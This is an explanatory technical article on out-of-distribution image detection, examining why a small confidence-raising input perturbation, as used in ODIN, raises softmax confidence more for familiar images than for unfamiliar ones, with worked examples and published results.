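# Why familiar inputs respond more strongly than unfamiliar ones to confidence-raising perturbations

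## Classifier confidence, unfamiliar inputs and small input changes

An image classifier is trained on a fixed set of classes, but in use it may receive images of anything. To detect unfamiliar images, researchers have studied the classifier's sensitivity, meaning how far its output moves when the input changes slightly. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) observed that a small input change chosen to raise the classifier's confidence tends to raise it more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. One might expect the reverse, since training never covered the unfamiliar images and the output could be less steady there.

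### Logits, margins and the softmax score

A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, and computes a raw score, or logit, for each class it knows. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. A margin is the top logit minus the logit of one rival class, and the mean margin averages this over all the rivals. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It divides each logit fᵢ by a number T, the temperature, then exponentiates the results and scales them to sum to one:

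pᵢ = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

Training uses T = 1. The largest of these probabilities is the softmax score, which serves as the network's confidence. For a given T, the score depends only on the margins. If mⱼ is the margin over rival j, the score equals 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ/T)), where the sum is over all rivals, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change the score.

If a ten-class network gives an image a top logit of 5 and the other nine logits are 0, its softmax score at temperature T = 1 is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) = 148.4 / 157.4, or 0.943. At T = 1000 the score is about 0.1005, barely above the 0.1 of a uniform guess. A second image whose top logit exceeds each of the others by 3 would score 0.691 at T = 1 and 0.1003 at T = 1000. The high-temperature scores still rank the two images in the same order, which is all a detector needs, though they look useless as probabilities. When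 the margins are uneven, changing the temperature can reorder images. Temperature never changes which class scores highest, but it does change how much the score moves when the input changes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Liang and Li use two probability distributions over images. The network trains on a sample from one of them. A familiar, or in-distribution, input is a new draw from that same distribution, usually a held-out test image, and an unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input is a draw from the other. This definition is loose, because two different distributions can overlap almost everywhere. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detection methods, requires essentially all of the unfamiliar distribution to fall where the familiar one has essentially no probability. Its example is a photograph of a car given to a classifier of animals. A blurry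 photograph of a dog still counts as familiar under this definition, because "dog" is one of the classes the network was trained on. Most experiments on the subject therefore use images of classes that were absent from the network's training data.

Novelty detection is closely related to out-of-distribution detection. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that novelty detection treats all normal data as a single class, whereas out-of-distribution detection starts from a multi-class classifier that must still classify its known classes correctly.

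Unfamiliar inputs also vary in how closely they resemble the training data. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, divides them into near sets, which differ from the training data only in what they depict, and far sets, which also differ obviously in their general look. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects. The far sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

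This rule doesn't work for ImageNet, because its thousand classes are so varied that almost any photograph resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the unfamiliar sets for ImageNet by how difficult they were for existing detectors, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same split. Detectors are therefore expected to do better on ImageNet's far sets, which were labelled far because they were easier.

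Many explanations in this area assume that realistic images occupy only a thin region of the space of all inputs, called the data manifold, because most possible arrangements of pixels look like static. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) says only that data "tend to lie near" a low-dimensional surface. A single surface is probably too simple a model. One can imagine morphing any handwritten 2 into any other 2 through a series of 2s, but a morph from a 2 to an 8 passes through shapes that are neither. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022), Brown, Caterini and colleagues tested whether classes form separate pieces by training one image generator per class and comparing the set with a single generator on the same computing budget. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the separate generators improved a standard image-quality score, where lower is better,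 from 19.1 to 13.5, while splitting the data at random worsened it to 23.7. On CIFAR-100 the separate generators did worse, which the researchers attributed to having too few images per class. They also found that the estimated number of dimensions varied widely between classes in every dataset but one. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites these results as evidence for a union of manifolds.

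The manifold is an idealisation, and unfamiliar inputs can still lie on it, since a photograph of an unseen class can be realistic. Liang and colleagues trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the remaining 20 as unfamiliar inputs. They describe the two groups as lying on the same manifold.

### Confidence as a detector

A detector gives every image a score and accepts those above a threshold as familiar. Two measures of its quality are common in the literature. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better.

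Suppose 18 of 20 familiar images score 0.99, one scores 0.80 and one scores 0.40, while four unfamiliar images score 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30. That makes 80 familiar–unfamiliar pairs. The familiar image scores higher in all 72 pairs that include one of the 18 high scorers, in two pairs that include the image at 0.80, and in one that includes the image at 0.40. AUROC is therefore 75/80, or about 94%. Accepting 95% of the familiar images means accepting 19 of them, which requires a threshold of 0.80. Two of the four unfamiliar images score above that threshold, so FPR95 is 50%. A high AUROC can go with a poor FPR95 because a few low-scoring familiar images lower the threshold.

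FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ in which images they count as positives. Liang and colleagues count familiar images as the positives, as does the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), and the definition above follows them. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar images as the positives. Swapping the roles doesn't change AUROC, but FPR95 becomes the share of familiar images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the example, that is 2 out of 20, or 10%, with the same detector and scores.

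The simplest detector uses only the softmax score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline for later methods. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, it separated familiar images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. The AUROC was 85% with an MNIST classifier and images of typeface characters.

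The score can be badly wrong if read as a probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to the MNIST classifier, and its softmax score averaged 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. In the ten-class example, a margin of 5 yields 94% confidence whatever the image shows. Real digits still tended to score higher than the noise, giving an AUROC of 90%, so whatever use the score has is in ranking inputs.

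Liang and colleagues reported the baseline's results on a DenseNet, a type of deep image classifier. When the network had trained on CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images were crops from Tiny ImageNet, AUROC was 95.3% and FPR95 was 34.7%. After training on CIFAR-100, the figures were 83.0% and 67.8%. The network trained on 80 classes reached an AUROC of only 76.6% against the 20 held-out classes. The strangest result was for random noise on the CIFAR-100 network. AUROC was 81.8%, but FPR95 was 95.4%, so a threshold that kept 95% of the real images would also have accepted 95.4% of the noise images. Presumably the network gave a small share of familiar images lower confidence than nearly all the noise images.

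Distance from the training data does not reliably make the job easier either. Zhang and colleagues measured the softmax score's AUROC on near and far sets:

| Training data | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0% | 85.2% |

On CIFAR-100 the far images were the harder ones to catch, although digits and textures look nothing like the training set.

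### Gradients and small steps

Relying on confidence alone still leaves many mistakes, but how the output changes when the input is perturbed may provide more information. A response is the change in a specified output, such as the softmax score or a margin, caused by a specified perturbation of the input. Both the output and the perturbation need to be specified because the same image can have a strong response under one choice and a weak response under another.

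For a single output g, the input gradient ∇g lists the rates at which g changes as each input value changes. When g is smooth and the change δ is small,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + Σᵢ (∂g/∂xᵢ) δᵢ

Suppose no input value may move by more than ε. Each term of the sum is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its derivative. The best step is therefore δ = ε · sign(∇g). Every term then contributes its absolute value, and g rises by about

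ε Σᵢ |∂g/∂xᵢ| = ε‖∇g‖₁

where the 1-norm ‖·‖₁ is just that sum of absolute values.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the sign step as a quick way to make classifiers fail. They followed the gradient of the training loss to push the network away from the correct label. Liang and colleagues used the same arithmetic for the opposite purpose, to raise the logarithm of the softmax score for the class that already ranked highest, which requires no label. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule that the type of limit on the step determines which norm of the gradient matters. If the limit is on the step's Euclidean length, the best step follows the gradient and gains ε times its 2-norm, the square root of the sum of its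 squared entries.

A random step of the same size usually changes g far less. If each input value is shifted by ε or −ε with equal probability, the terms have random signs and largely cancel. The average change in g is zero, and the typical (root-mean-square) change is ε‖∇g‖₂. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. If every derivative had size 0.01 and ε were 0.001, the sign step would raise g by 0.031, while a random step would typically change it by 0.00055, about 55 times less. This ratio is the square root of the number of input values, which is the largest it can be, and it is smaller when the gradient is concentrated on a few pixels.

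Experiments and theory on changing a classifier's label support this. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a classifier with d inputs, a push in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest label-changing push to change the label, provided the boundary between classes does not curve too much. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example of a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs where the factor is at least 15. The direction of the push also mattered in training. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier got 89.4% of sign-step images wrong. Training with random ±ε noise reduced that only to 86.2%, while training on sign-step images reduced it to 17.9%.

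The first-order rule is a good guide for small steps and gets worse as ε grows. Many image classifiers are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a sign step typically leaves its starting region and crosses significantly more boundaries than a step in a random direction, so the network is usually not exactly linear over the whole step. But the slope can still change little at each boundary, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched the damage they measured.

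The input gradient describes only one output, so researchers describe all outputs together with the Jacobian, a matrix of rates of change with a row for each class and a column for each input value. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measure the matrix's overall size by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, usually called the Jacobian norm. Adding independent Gaussian noise of small variance σ² to every input value produces an expected squared change in the outputs of approximately σ² times the squared Jacobian norm. Novak and colleagues compute the norm for the class probabilities, after finding that the logit version predicted test performance less well.

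The Jacobian norm therefore measures the average response to noise, over all directions and all classes. The effect of a confidence-raising step depends only on the 1-norm of the gradient of a single output, so one of two images can have the larger Jacobian norm but the smaller gradient 1-norm.

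## The argument that unfamiliar inputs should be more sensitive

The expectation that unfamiliar inputs respond more strongly than familiar ones rests on a five-step argument:

1. Training flattens the classifier's function around the training data.
2. Training does not constrain the function anywhere else.
3. The Jacobian norm is therefore larger at inputs off the data manifold than at inputs on it.
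4. A larger Jacobian norm means a larger response to any small perturbation.
5. A small confidence-raising step therefore raises confidence more at unfamiliar inputs.

Some detectors still rely on the idea that unfamiliar inputs should be more sensitive. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats it as established that inputs off the manifold often produce larger gradients with respect to the input, and credits this observation to GradNorm, a detector from 2021. But *GradPCA* (2025) says GradNorm found the opposite, that familiar inputs typically produce stronger gradients. GradNorm also takes gradients with respect to the network's weights, not its input, so it is poor support for the claim whichever description is right.

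### Flatness near the training data

*The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) proposes a mechanism for premise 1. Gradient descent changes the weights in finite steps, which implicitly penalizes the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at each training point. A higher learning rate strengthens the penalty.

Small gradients with respect to the weights then tend to bring small gradients with respect to the input. Suppose the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, and let u be the gradient of some output g with respect to the product Wx. The gradient of g with respect to W is uxᵀ, whose size is ‖u‖‖x‖. The gradient with respect to x is Wᵀu, whose size is at most ‖W‖‖u‖, where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch any vector. Together these give

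‖∇ₓg‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W g‖

*On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman, 2023) proved a version of this for all outputs together, averaged over a dataset. The bound is useful only if ‖W‖ stays moderate, but weights can grow a lot in training.

Slopes at the training data do grow during training. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional relative of MNIST. They tracked the largest Jacobian norm at any training point, measuring the norm as the most the matrix stretches any direction. It grew to 63 times its initial value in a network with layers 256 units wide, and to 40 times in one with layers 65,536 units wide. This is expected, because a classifier that starts out giving similar outputs for all inputs has to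 become steeper somewhere to tell the classes apart.

The growth is compatible with a flattening pressure. *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) describes a large network learning to fit ten points on a parabola. The fitted curve became more complex during training, but it stayed about as short as the training error at each stage allowed. Training seems to add little more slope than the fit needs. Premise 1 is therefore plausible only as a comparison between places in the finished network, and it is false as a comparison between the finished network and the network before training.

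A good fit alone doesn't guarantee flatness either. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have a large margin and a tiny loss at a point while its output changes arbitrarily fast around that point. For example, a two-class network whose margin is 20 + 1000x has a confidence of almost exactly 1 at x = 0, but lowering x by 0.02 removes the whole margin.

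Real networks with nearly equal accuracy also differ widely in Jacobian norm. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST in several ways. Without regularisation, it reached 98.9% test accuracy with a Jacobian norm of 32.9. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, it reached 99.2% with a norm of 4.6.

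### Constraints away from the data

The training loss is an average over training images, so two networks can give the same outputs near all of them and different outputs elsewhere. Premise 2 is right to that extent. But the same weights compute the output everywhere, so changing the function near the data also changes it far away.

Gamba and colleagues show that in networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero, the slope at any input can't exceed the product of the layers' maximum stretch factors. In practice, this limit is so loose that it rules out almost nothing. For ResNet50, a deep image classifier trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found that the limit was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest slope they measured at the images.

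The bigger problem with premise 2 is that a function can be flat as well as steep where data don't constrain it. Khromov and Singh's networks were much flatter before training than after it. If training had changed the function only near the training data, unfamiliar inputs would have been the less sensitive ones. The argument needs a further reason to think that the function becomes steep in regions without data.

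In a two-dimensional toy problem, Khromov and Singh could check the whole input space. They trained a network on three overlapping classes of points until it classified every training point correctly, then computed the slope at a million points. The largest slope was 144.2, only 6% above the 135.8 at the steepest training point. The function was steepest near the decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes, and those boundaries ran close to the data. But a plane that is well covered with data has little area off the manifold, so this example is weak evidence about images.

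### Sensitivity on and off the manifold

The main evidence for premise 3 comes from Novak and colleagues. They trained a fully connected ReLU network with 20 layers of 200 units on MNIST, repeated the training 128 times and averaged the results. The networks classified all their training images correctly. The researchers then measured sensitivity along three kinds of closed path through input space:

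- a random ellipse centred on the origin, whose points were about as far from the origin as the training images but looked like noise
- an ellipse through three training digits of different classes
- an ellipse through three training digits of the same class

To construct an ellipse through three digits, they mapped the digits to the corners of an equilateral triangle, drew the circle through the corners and mapped that circle back into the space of images. The points on the ellipse between the digits are blends of the three. A blend of three 2s is more likely to look like a real digit than a blend of a 2, a 5 and an 8, so an ellipse through digits of the same class should stay closer to the manifold.

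They measured sensitivity by the Jacobian norm of the class probabilities and by the number of transitions between the network's linear regions. A transition happens when a ReLU unit switches on or off, so they recorded which units were on at closely spaced points and counted the switches between neighbouring points.

The Jacobian norm dropped sharply as the path approached each training digit and rose again between them. It was higher between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class, and it stayed uniform along the random ellipses. Transitions followed the same pattern. In a separate 15-layer network, the researchers mapped the transition boundaries of the last layer before the logits on a flat slice through three training points. After training, those points lay in areas with relatively few boundaries.

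Part of this result was inevitable, because the probability of "2" has to fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 on a path from a 2 to a 5. The Jacobian norm must therefore be large somewhere along the path, whether or not the blends are realistic images. The same-class paths mostly avoid this problem. The comparison also differs from the one that matters for detection, since it used training images instead of held-out ones as points near the data, and noise and blends instead of photographs of unseen classes as points away from it.

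The choice to use probabilities rather than logits matters most for the later steps. Probabilities can look flat near the data because they saturate, even where the logits are steep. When Novak and colleagues analysed how the norm varies between individual test images, they assumed that the size of the logit derivatives hardly changes across input space, and the formulas they derived tracked their measurements on CIFAR-10 networks. If that assumption is roughly right, premise 3 can hold for probabilities but fail for logits.

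The two versions of the norm can correlate quite differently with test loss across the same networks. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran, 2020) compared convolutional networks of four designs trained on CIFAR-10. The correlation with test loss was 0.41 for the logit Jacobian norm but only 0.12 for the probability version. Novak and colleagues' opposite finding came from fully connected networks.

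Measurements on logits give premise 3 much weaker support. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, Gamba and colleagues found that the logit Jacobian norm at images of random pixels closely matched the norm at training images. Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest Jacobian norms in a ResNet18 classifier and made a million blends of them. The norms at the blends were higher than those across the ImageNet training set, but by less than a factor of two. This difference probably overstates the effect of leaving the manifold, since the blends were made from the images with the highest norms.

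Transitions don't depend on the softmax, so they are better evidence that the network itself behaves differently near its data. But they show how often the slope changes, not how large it is. The evidence on them is also mixed. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest place where a unit switches in networks trained on MNIST, and got similar results when it started from training or test images instead.

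Training time may explain the disagreement. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which the number of linear regions near the data fell markedly only in the last phase of training, as the networks became more robust to adversarial steps. Novak and colleagues trained their networks until they classified every training image correctly, whereas at least one network in the 2019 study trained for only 20 epochs, or passes through the data.

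### Adversarially perturbed images as a stand-in

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, compared the norm of the logits' Jacobian at ordinary MNIST images and at perturbed copies of them. They made the copies with DeepFool, an attack that treats the nearest decision boundary as flat, moves the image towards it and repeats until the predicted class changes. For the ordinary network, the perturbation averaged about 21% of the image's Euclidean length.

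They did this for an ordinary network and for networks with three defences. Two of the defences are adversarial training, which adds perturbed images with their correct labels to the training set, and Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the Jacobian norm at the training images in an extra phase of training.

| Training | Norm at originals | Norm after DeepFool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.188 | 1.34 |
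| Adversarial training | 0.141 | 0.143 | 1.01 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 0.0315 | 0.055 | 1.75 |
| Both | 0.0301 | 0.0545 | 1.81 |

(These norms can't be compared with the 32.9 that Hoffman and colleagues report, because multiplying all pixel values by a constant divides every derivative by the same constant.)

In the ordinary network the norm was 34% higher at the perturbed images, as premise 3 would predict. But these images are only a proxy for unfamiliar inputs. A perturbed 7 usually still looks like a 7, and DeepFool moves images to a decision boundary, which is where Khromov and Singh's toy network was steepest. The higher norm may therefore come from being near a boundary and have little to do with leaving the manifold. A photograph of an unseen class hasn't been moved to a boundary and may lie far from one. The MNIST classifier was 91% confident on noise, for instance, so most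 of those inputs were probably not near a boundary.

Training penalised the regularised network's norm only at the original images, where it fell by 78%, but it also fell by 71% at the perturbed images. Flattening the function at the data therefore also flattened it some distance away, which contradicts the strict form of premise 2. But the norm fell more at the original images, so the ratio of the norm at perturbed images to the norm at original images increased, which is the kind of contrast that premise 1 needs. DeepFool had to find new perturbed images for each network, so the 71% figure compares different sets of images.

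### Measurements from 2026

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* measured a related kind of sensitivity, which is how sharply the loss curves when the weights change. Compared with familiar images, the largest curvature in a CIFAR-10 network was 6.1 times as high for similar unfamiliar images and 16.9 times as high for very different ones. For CIFAR-100, the factors were 2.2 and 7.4. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes, total curvature was 1.7 times as high for similar unfamiliar images as for familiar ones.

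These differences are large and consistent, and they involve real unfamiliar images, but they concern perturbations to the weights, not the input. Gamba and colleagues derive a link between the two for networks trained with squared error. Once training has settled, the average input gradient of the loss on the training data has an upper limit that rises with this curvature. But a higher limit doesn't imply a higher gradient, and the theorem covers only data on which training has settled, so it doesn't apply to unfamiliar images.

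*Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) reports that in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the Jacobian from a layer's activations to the output came to line up with the directions in which those activations vary across the data. The network became mainly responsive to the kinds of changes that real images produce. This is compatible with premise 3, because it compares different directions at familiar inputs, not familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. But it means that the response at a familiar image can be strong in some directions even if the average over all directions is low.

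### From the overall norm to one output's slope

Premise 4 can be checked without an experiment. Hoffman and colleagues give the usual version, that larger components of the Jacobian make the prediction more unstable. This is true of the average response of all outputs to random noise, but for a single output and a single direction, the Jacobian norm only sets an upper limit on the response. For example, the gradient of the margin between two logits has a 2-norm of at most √2 times the Jacobian norm. Jakubovitz and Giryes use this limit to derive a minimum distance to the nearest decision boundary. But the gradient can also be zero, however large the Jacobian norm is.

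Consider a network with two classes and a single input value. At an unfamiliar input, increasing that value raises the top logit at a rate of 5 and the rival logit at a rate of 4, so the Jacobian norm is √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4. At a familiar input, the top logit rises at a rate of 1 and the rival falls at a rate of 1, so the norm is about 1.4. But confidence depends on the margin between the logits, whose slope is 5 − 4 = 1 at the unfamiliar input and 1 − (−1) = 2 at the familiar one.

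Suppose also that the logits are 1 and 0 at both inputs, so both start with a confidence of p = 0.731. The slope of the confidence is the slope of the margin times p(1 − p), which is 0.197 here. A step of 0.01 then raises confidence by about 0.002 at the unfamiliar input and 0.004 at the familiar one. The unfamiliar input has half the response despite a Jacobian norm 4.5 times as large, because most of its sensitivity consists of both logits rising together, which does not change the softmax output.

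The example uses the logit Jacobian and would not work with the probability Jacobian that Novak and colleagues measured. With two classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so one rises as fast as the other falls, and the norm is √2 times the 2-norm of the confidence gradient. But with three classes, a larger norm can accompany a slower rise in confidence. If the top probability and its two rivals have slopes of 0.1, 0.4 and −0.5, the norm is 0.65. If the slopes are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, the norm is only 0.24, but confidence rises twice as fast. The first norm is larger because most of the change is probability moving between the two rivals.

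Even with two classes, the Jacobian norm doesn't determine the response to a sign step, which depends on the gradient's 1-norm. A confidence gradient with one entry of 0.1 and zeros elsewhere has a 2-norm and a 1-norm of 0.1. Another with a hundred entries of 0.005 has a 2-norm of 0.05 and a 1-norm of 0.5, so it gives half the Jacobian norm but five times the response to a sign step.

Premise 4 would be a reasonable approximation for the logits if their gradients were all about equally long and at right angles to one another. The 2-norm of every margin gradient would then be √(2/K) times the Jacobian norm at every input, where K is the number of classes, or about 0.45 times the Jacobian norm with ten classes. An input with a larger Jacobian norm would therefore also have steeper margins. The approximation fails if the top logit and its rivals tend to move in opposite directions at familiar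 inputs and together at unfamiliar ones. In that case, familiar inputs can gain more confidence from the step even if premises 1 to 3 are true.

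## What happens when a small step raises confidence

The argument's conclusion is that a small confidence-raising step raises confidence more for unfamiliar images. This is easier to test than the argument's premises because it concerns a single output and a single perturbation. Liang and colleagues used this kind of step in ODIN (out-of-distribution detector for neural networks), but on most of their image sets the familiar images responded more strongly. ODIN works on a trained classifier and leaves its weights unchanged.

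### How ODIN scores an image

ODIN has three settings: a temperature T, a step size ε and a threshold δ. For each image x, it does the following:

1. It runs x through the network and computes the softmax score S(x; T).
2. It computes the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to the input values.
3. It moves every input value by ε in whichever direction raises the score.
4. It runs the moved image x̃ through the network and computes S(x̃; T).
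5. It accepts the image as familiar if this second score is above δ.

The moved image is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

ODIN uses the moved image only for detection, and the classifier still labels the original one.

Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar set. They tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 step sizes from 0 to 0.004, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95. They then set δ so that ODIN accepted 95% of the familiar images. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the best ε was usually 0.0014. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a third of one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

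The detector applies the step to every image, familiar or unfamiliar, so nearly all scores rise. If every log score rose by the same amount, detection would not improve, because the threshold would rise with them. The step helps only if it changes how the images rank by score. For FPR95, the scores of familiar images near the threshold have to rise more than those of unfamiliar images near it.

Those familiar images are atypical. The DenseNet correctly classified up to 98.5% of the CIFAR-10 images with the highest 80% of ODIN scores, but only about 82% of the rest. The average response of all familiar images may therefore poorly predict whether the step improves FPR95.

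### The size of the gradients

To first order, a small step raises an image's log score by ε‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁, so familiar images should gain more if this 1-norm is larger for them. Liang and colleagues computed this norm at T = 1000 for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and found that it tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most of the unfamiliar ones.

This doesn't yet show that familiarity matters, because familiar images also tend to start with higher scores, and the gradient could depend on the starting score. The researchers therefore averaged the 1-norm over images with the same softmax score. The familiar images still tended to have the larger norm, and a comparison at T = 1 gave a similar result. Controlling for the starting score matters most at T = 1, where a score close to 1 has almost no room to rise.

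Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have a score of 0.90 at T = 1, and their gradient 1-norms are 40 and 15. A step with ε = 0.0014 raises their log scores by 0.056 and 0.021, and so raises their scores to 0.952 and 0.919. A detector can then separate the two images with a threshold of 0.93, which no threshold could do before the step.

The equal-score comparison is the most direct evidence for the finding, but Liang and colleagues published the norms as curves, without numbers for how much the two groups' norms differed. The curves are also averages, and they are presumably least reliable at the extremes, where one of the groups has few images.

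The result contradicts the conclusion of the five-step argument but is compatible with premise 3, because a larger Jacobian norm does not guarantee a larger gradient 1-norm.

Detection got worse when ε was very large, which the researchers attribute to the higher-order terms that the first-order rule leaves out.

### How much of the improvement comes from the step

ODIN's best-known result is a fall in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%, for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 with cropped Tiny ImageNet images as the unfamiliar inputs. The plain softmax score at T = 1 gave 34.7%, and a step of 0.0014 at T = 1000 gave 4.3%. The fall therefore reflects both the step and the change in temperature.

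The two can be separated using an experiment in which Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on one unfamiliar set and tested it on the others. Their sets included Tiny ImageNet and two collections of scene photographs, LSUN and iSUN. For the cropped versions, they cut a 32 × 32 patch out of each photograph, and for the resized versions they shrank the whole photograph to 32 × 32. When they tuned on cropped LSUN, the best setting was T = 1000 with no step. When they tuned on any other set, it was T = 1000 with ε = 0.0014. The difference between these settings is the effect of the step at T = 1000. The table gives FPR95 for each:

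| Unfamiliar set | Softmax score, T = 1 | T = 1000, no step | T = 1000, ε = 0.0014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN, resized | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

Temperature scaling alone accounts for 28.1 of the 30.4 points of improvement in the best-known result, and for about 80% of the improvement on the three resized sets. The step then removes about half of the remaining errors on the resized sets and about a third on cropped Tiny ImageNet, but it adds 5.7 points of error on cropped LSUN.

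Small differences in this table may not mean much. With the same settings, the paper's main results list 3.8% for resized LSUN, compared with 4.8% here, and 8.7% for cropped LSUN, compared with 8.1% here. The effect on the resized sets is several times larger than these discrepancies, but the 2.3-point effect on cropped Tiny ImageNet is not much larger.

A Wide ResNet, another type of deep image classifier, showed the same pattern. At T = 1000, the best step for each set lowered FPR95 by 3.7 points on cropped Tiny ImageNet and by 7.4 to 8.0 points on the resized sets. On cropped LSUN, FPR95 rose from 21.8% without a step to between 28% and 31% with the steps tuned on other sets.

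Some of the tuned results used T = 1, so the step is responsible for the whole change. The clearest cases are for networks trained on CIFAR-100 or on 80 of its classes:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | ε | FPR95 without and with step | AUROC without and with step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 0.0024 | 88.3% → 0.5% | 83.2% → 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.0028 | 95.4% → 0.2% | 81.8% → 99.6% |
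| 80 classes | The other 20 classes | 0.0002 | 84.1% → 81.1% | 76.6% → 77.8% |

The low-scoring familiar images must have gained much more than the noise images did, because FPR95 on noise fell so far. The familiar images had only a slight advantage over images from the held-out classes, even though the researchers had chosen ε to maximize it.

### Raising scores other than the softmax score

If the finding were peculiar to the softmax or to high temperatures, it should disappear when the step raises a different score. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, trained classifiers with an extra output c between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the prediction is to be correct. No labels exist for such an output, so they gave the network a reason to learn it. During training, they replaced the probability p of the correct class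 with

p′ = c · p + (1 − c)

and used the loss −log p′ − λ log c. A low c moves the answer towards the correct label, but the network pays a penalty for it, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

If λ is 0.5 and the network gives the correct class a probability of only 0.2, lowering the confidence c from 1 to 0.5 reduces the loss from 1.61 to 0.86. If the probability is 0.95, the same change raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.37. The network therefore learns to lower c on images it is likely to get wrong.

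At test time, DeVries and Taylor moved each image by a sign step that raises c. They used no temperature, and they observed that c rose more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. They did not publish the sizes of the increases, but they did publish detection results for the same networks with and without the step. These results pool the cropped and resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN with iSUN, use a single threshold for all of them, and average five training runs:

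| Training data | Network | FPR95 without step | FPR95 with step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 28.9% | 16.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 19.2% | 11.2% |
| SVHN | DenseNet | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| SVHN | VGG13 | 4.3% | 4.1% |

The CIFAR-10 results, from three quite different network designs, are good evidence that the effect does not depend on a high temperature. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the step made almost no difference. The detectors were already good, but a 4% or 5% error rate still leaves room for improvement. It is unclear whether the familiar images had no advantage or tuning selected a tiny step.

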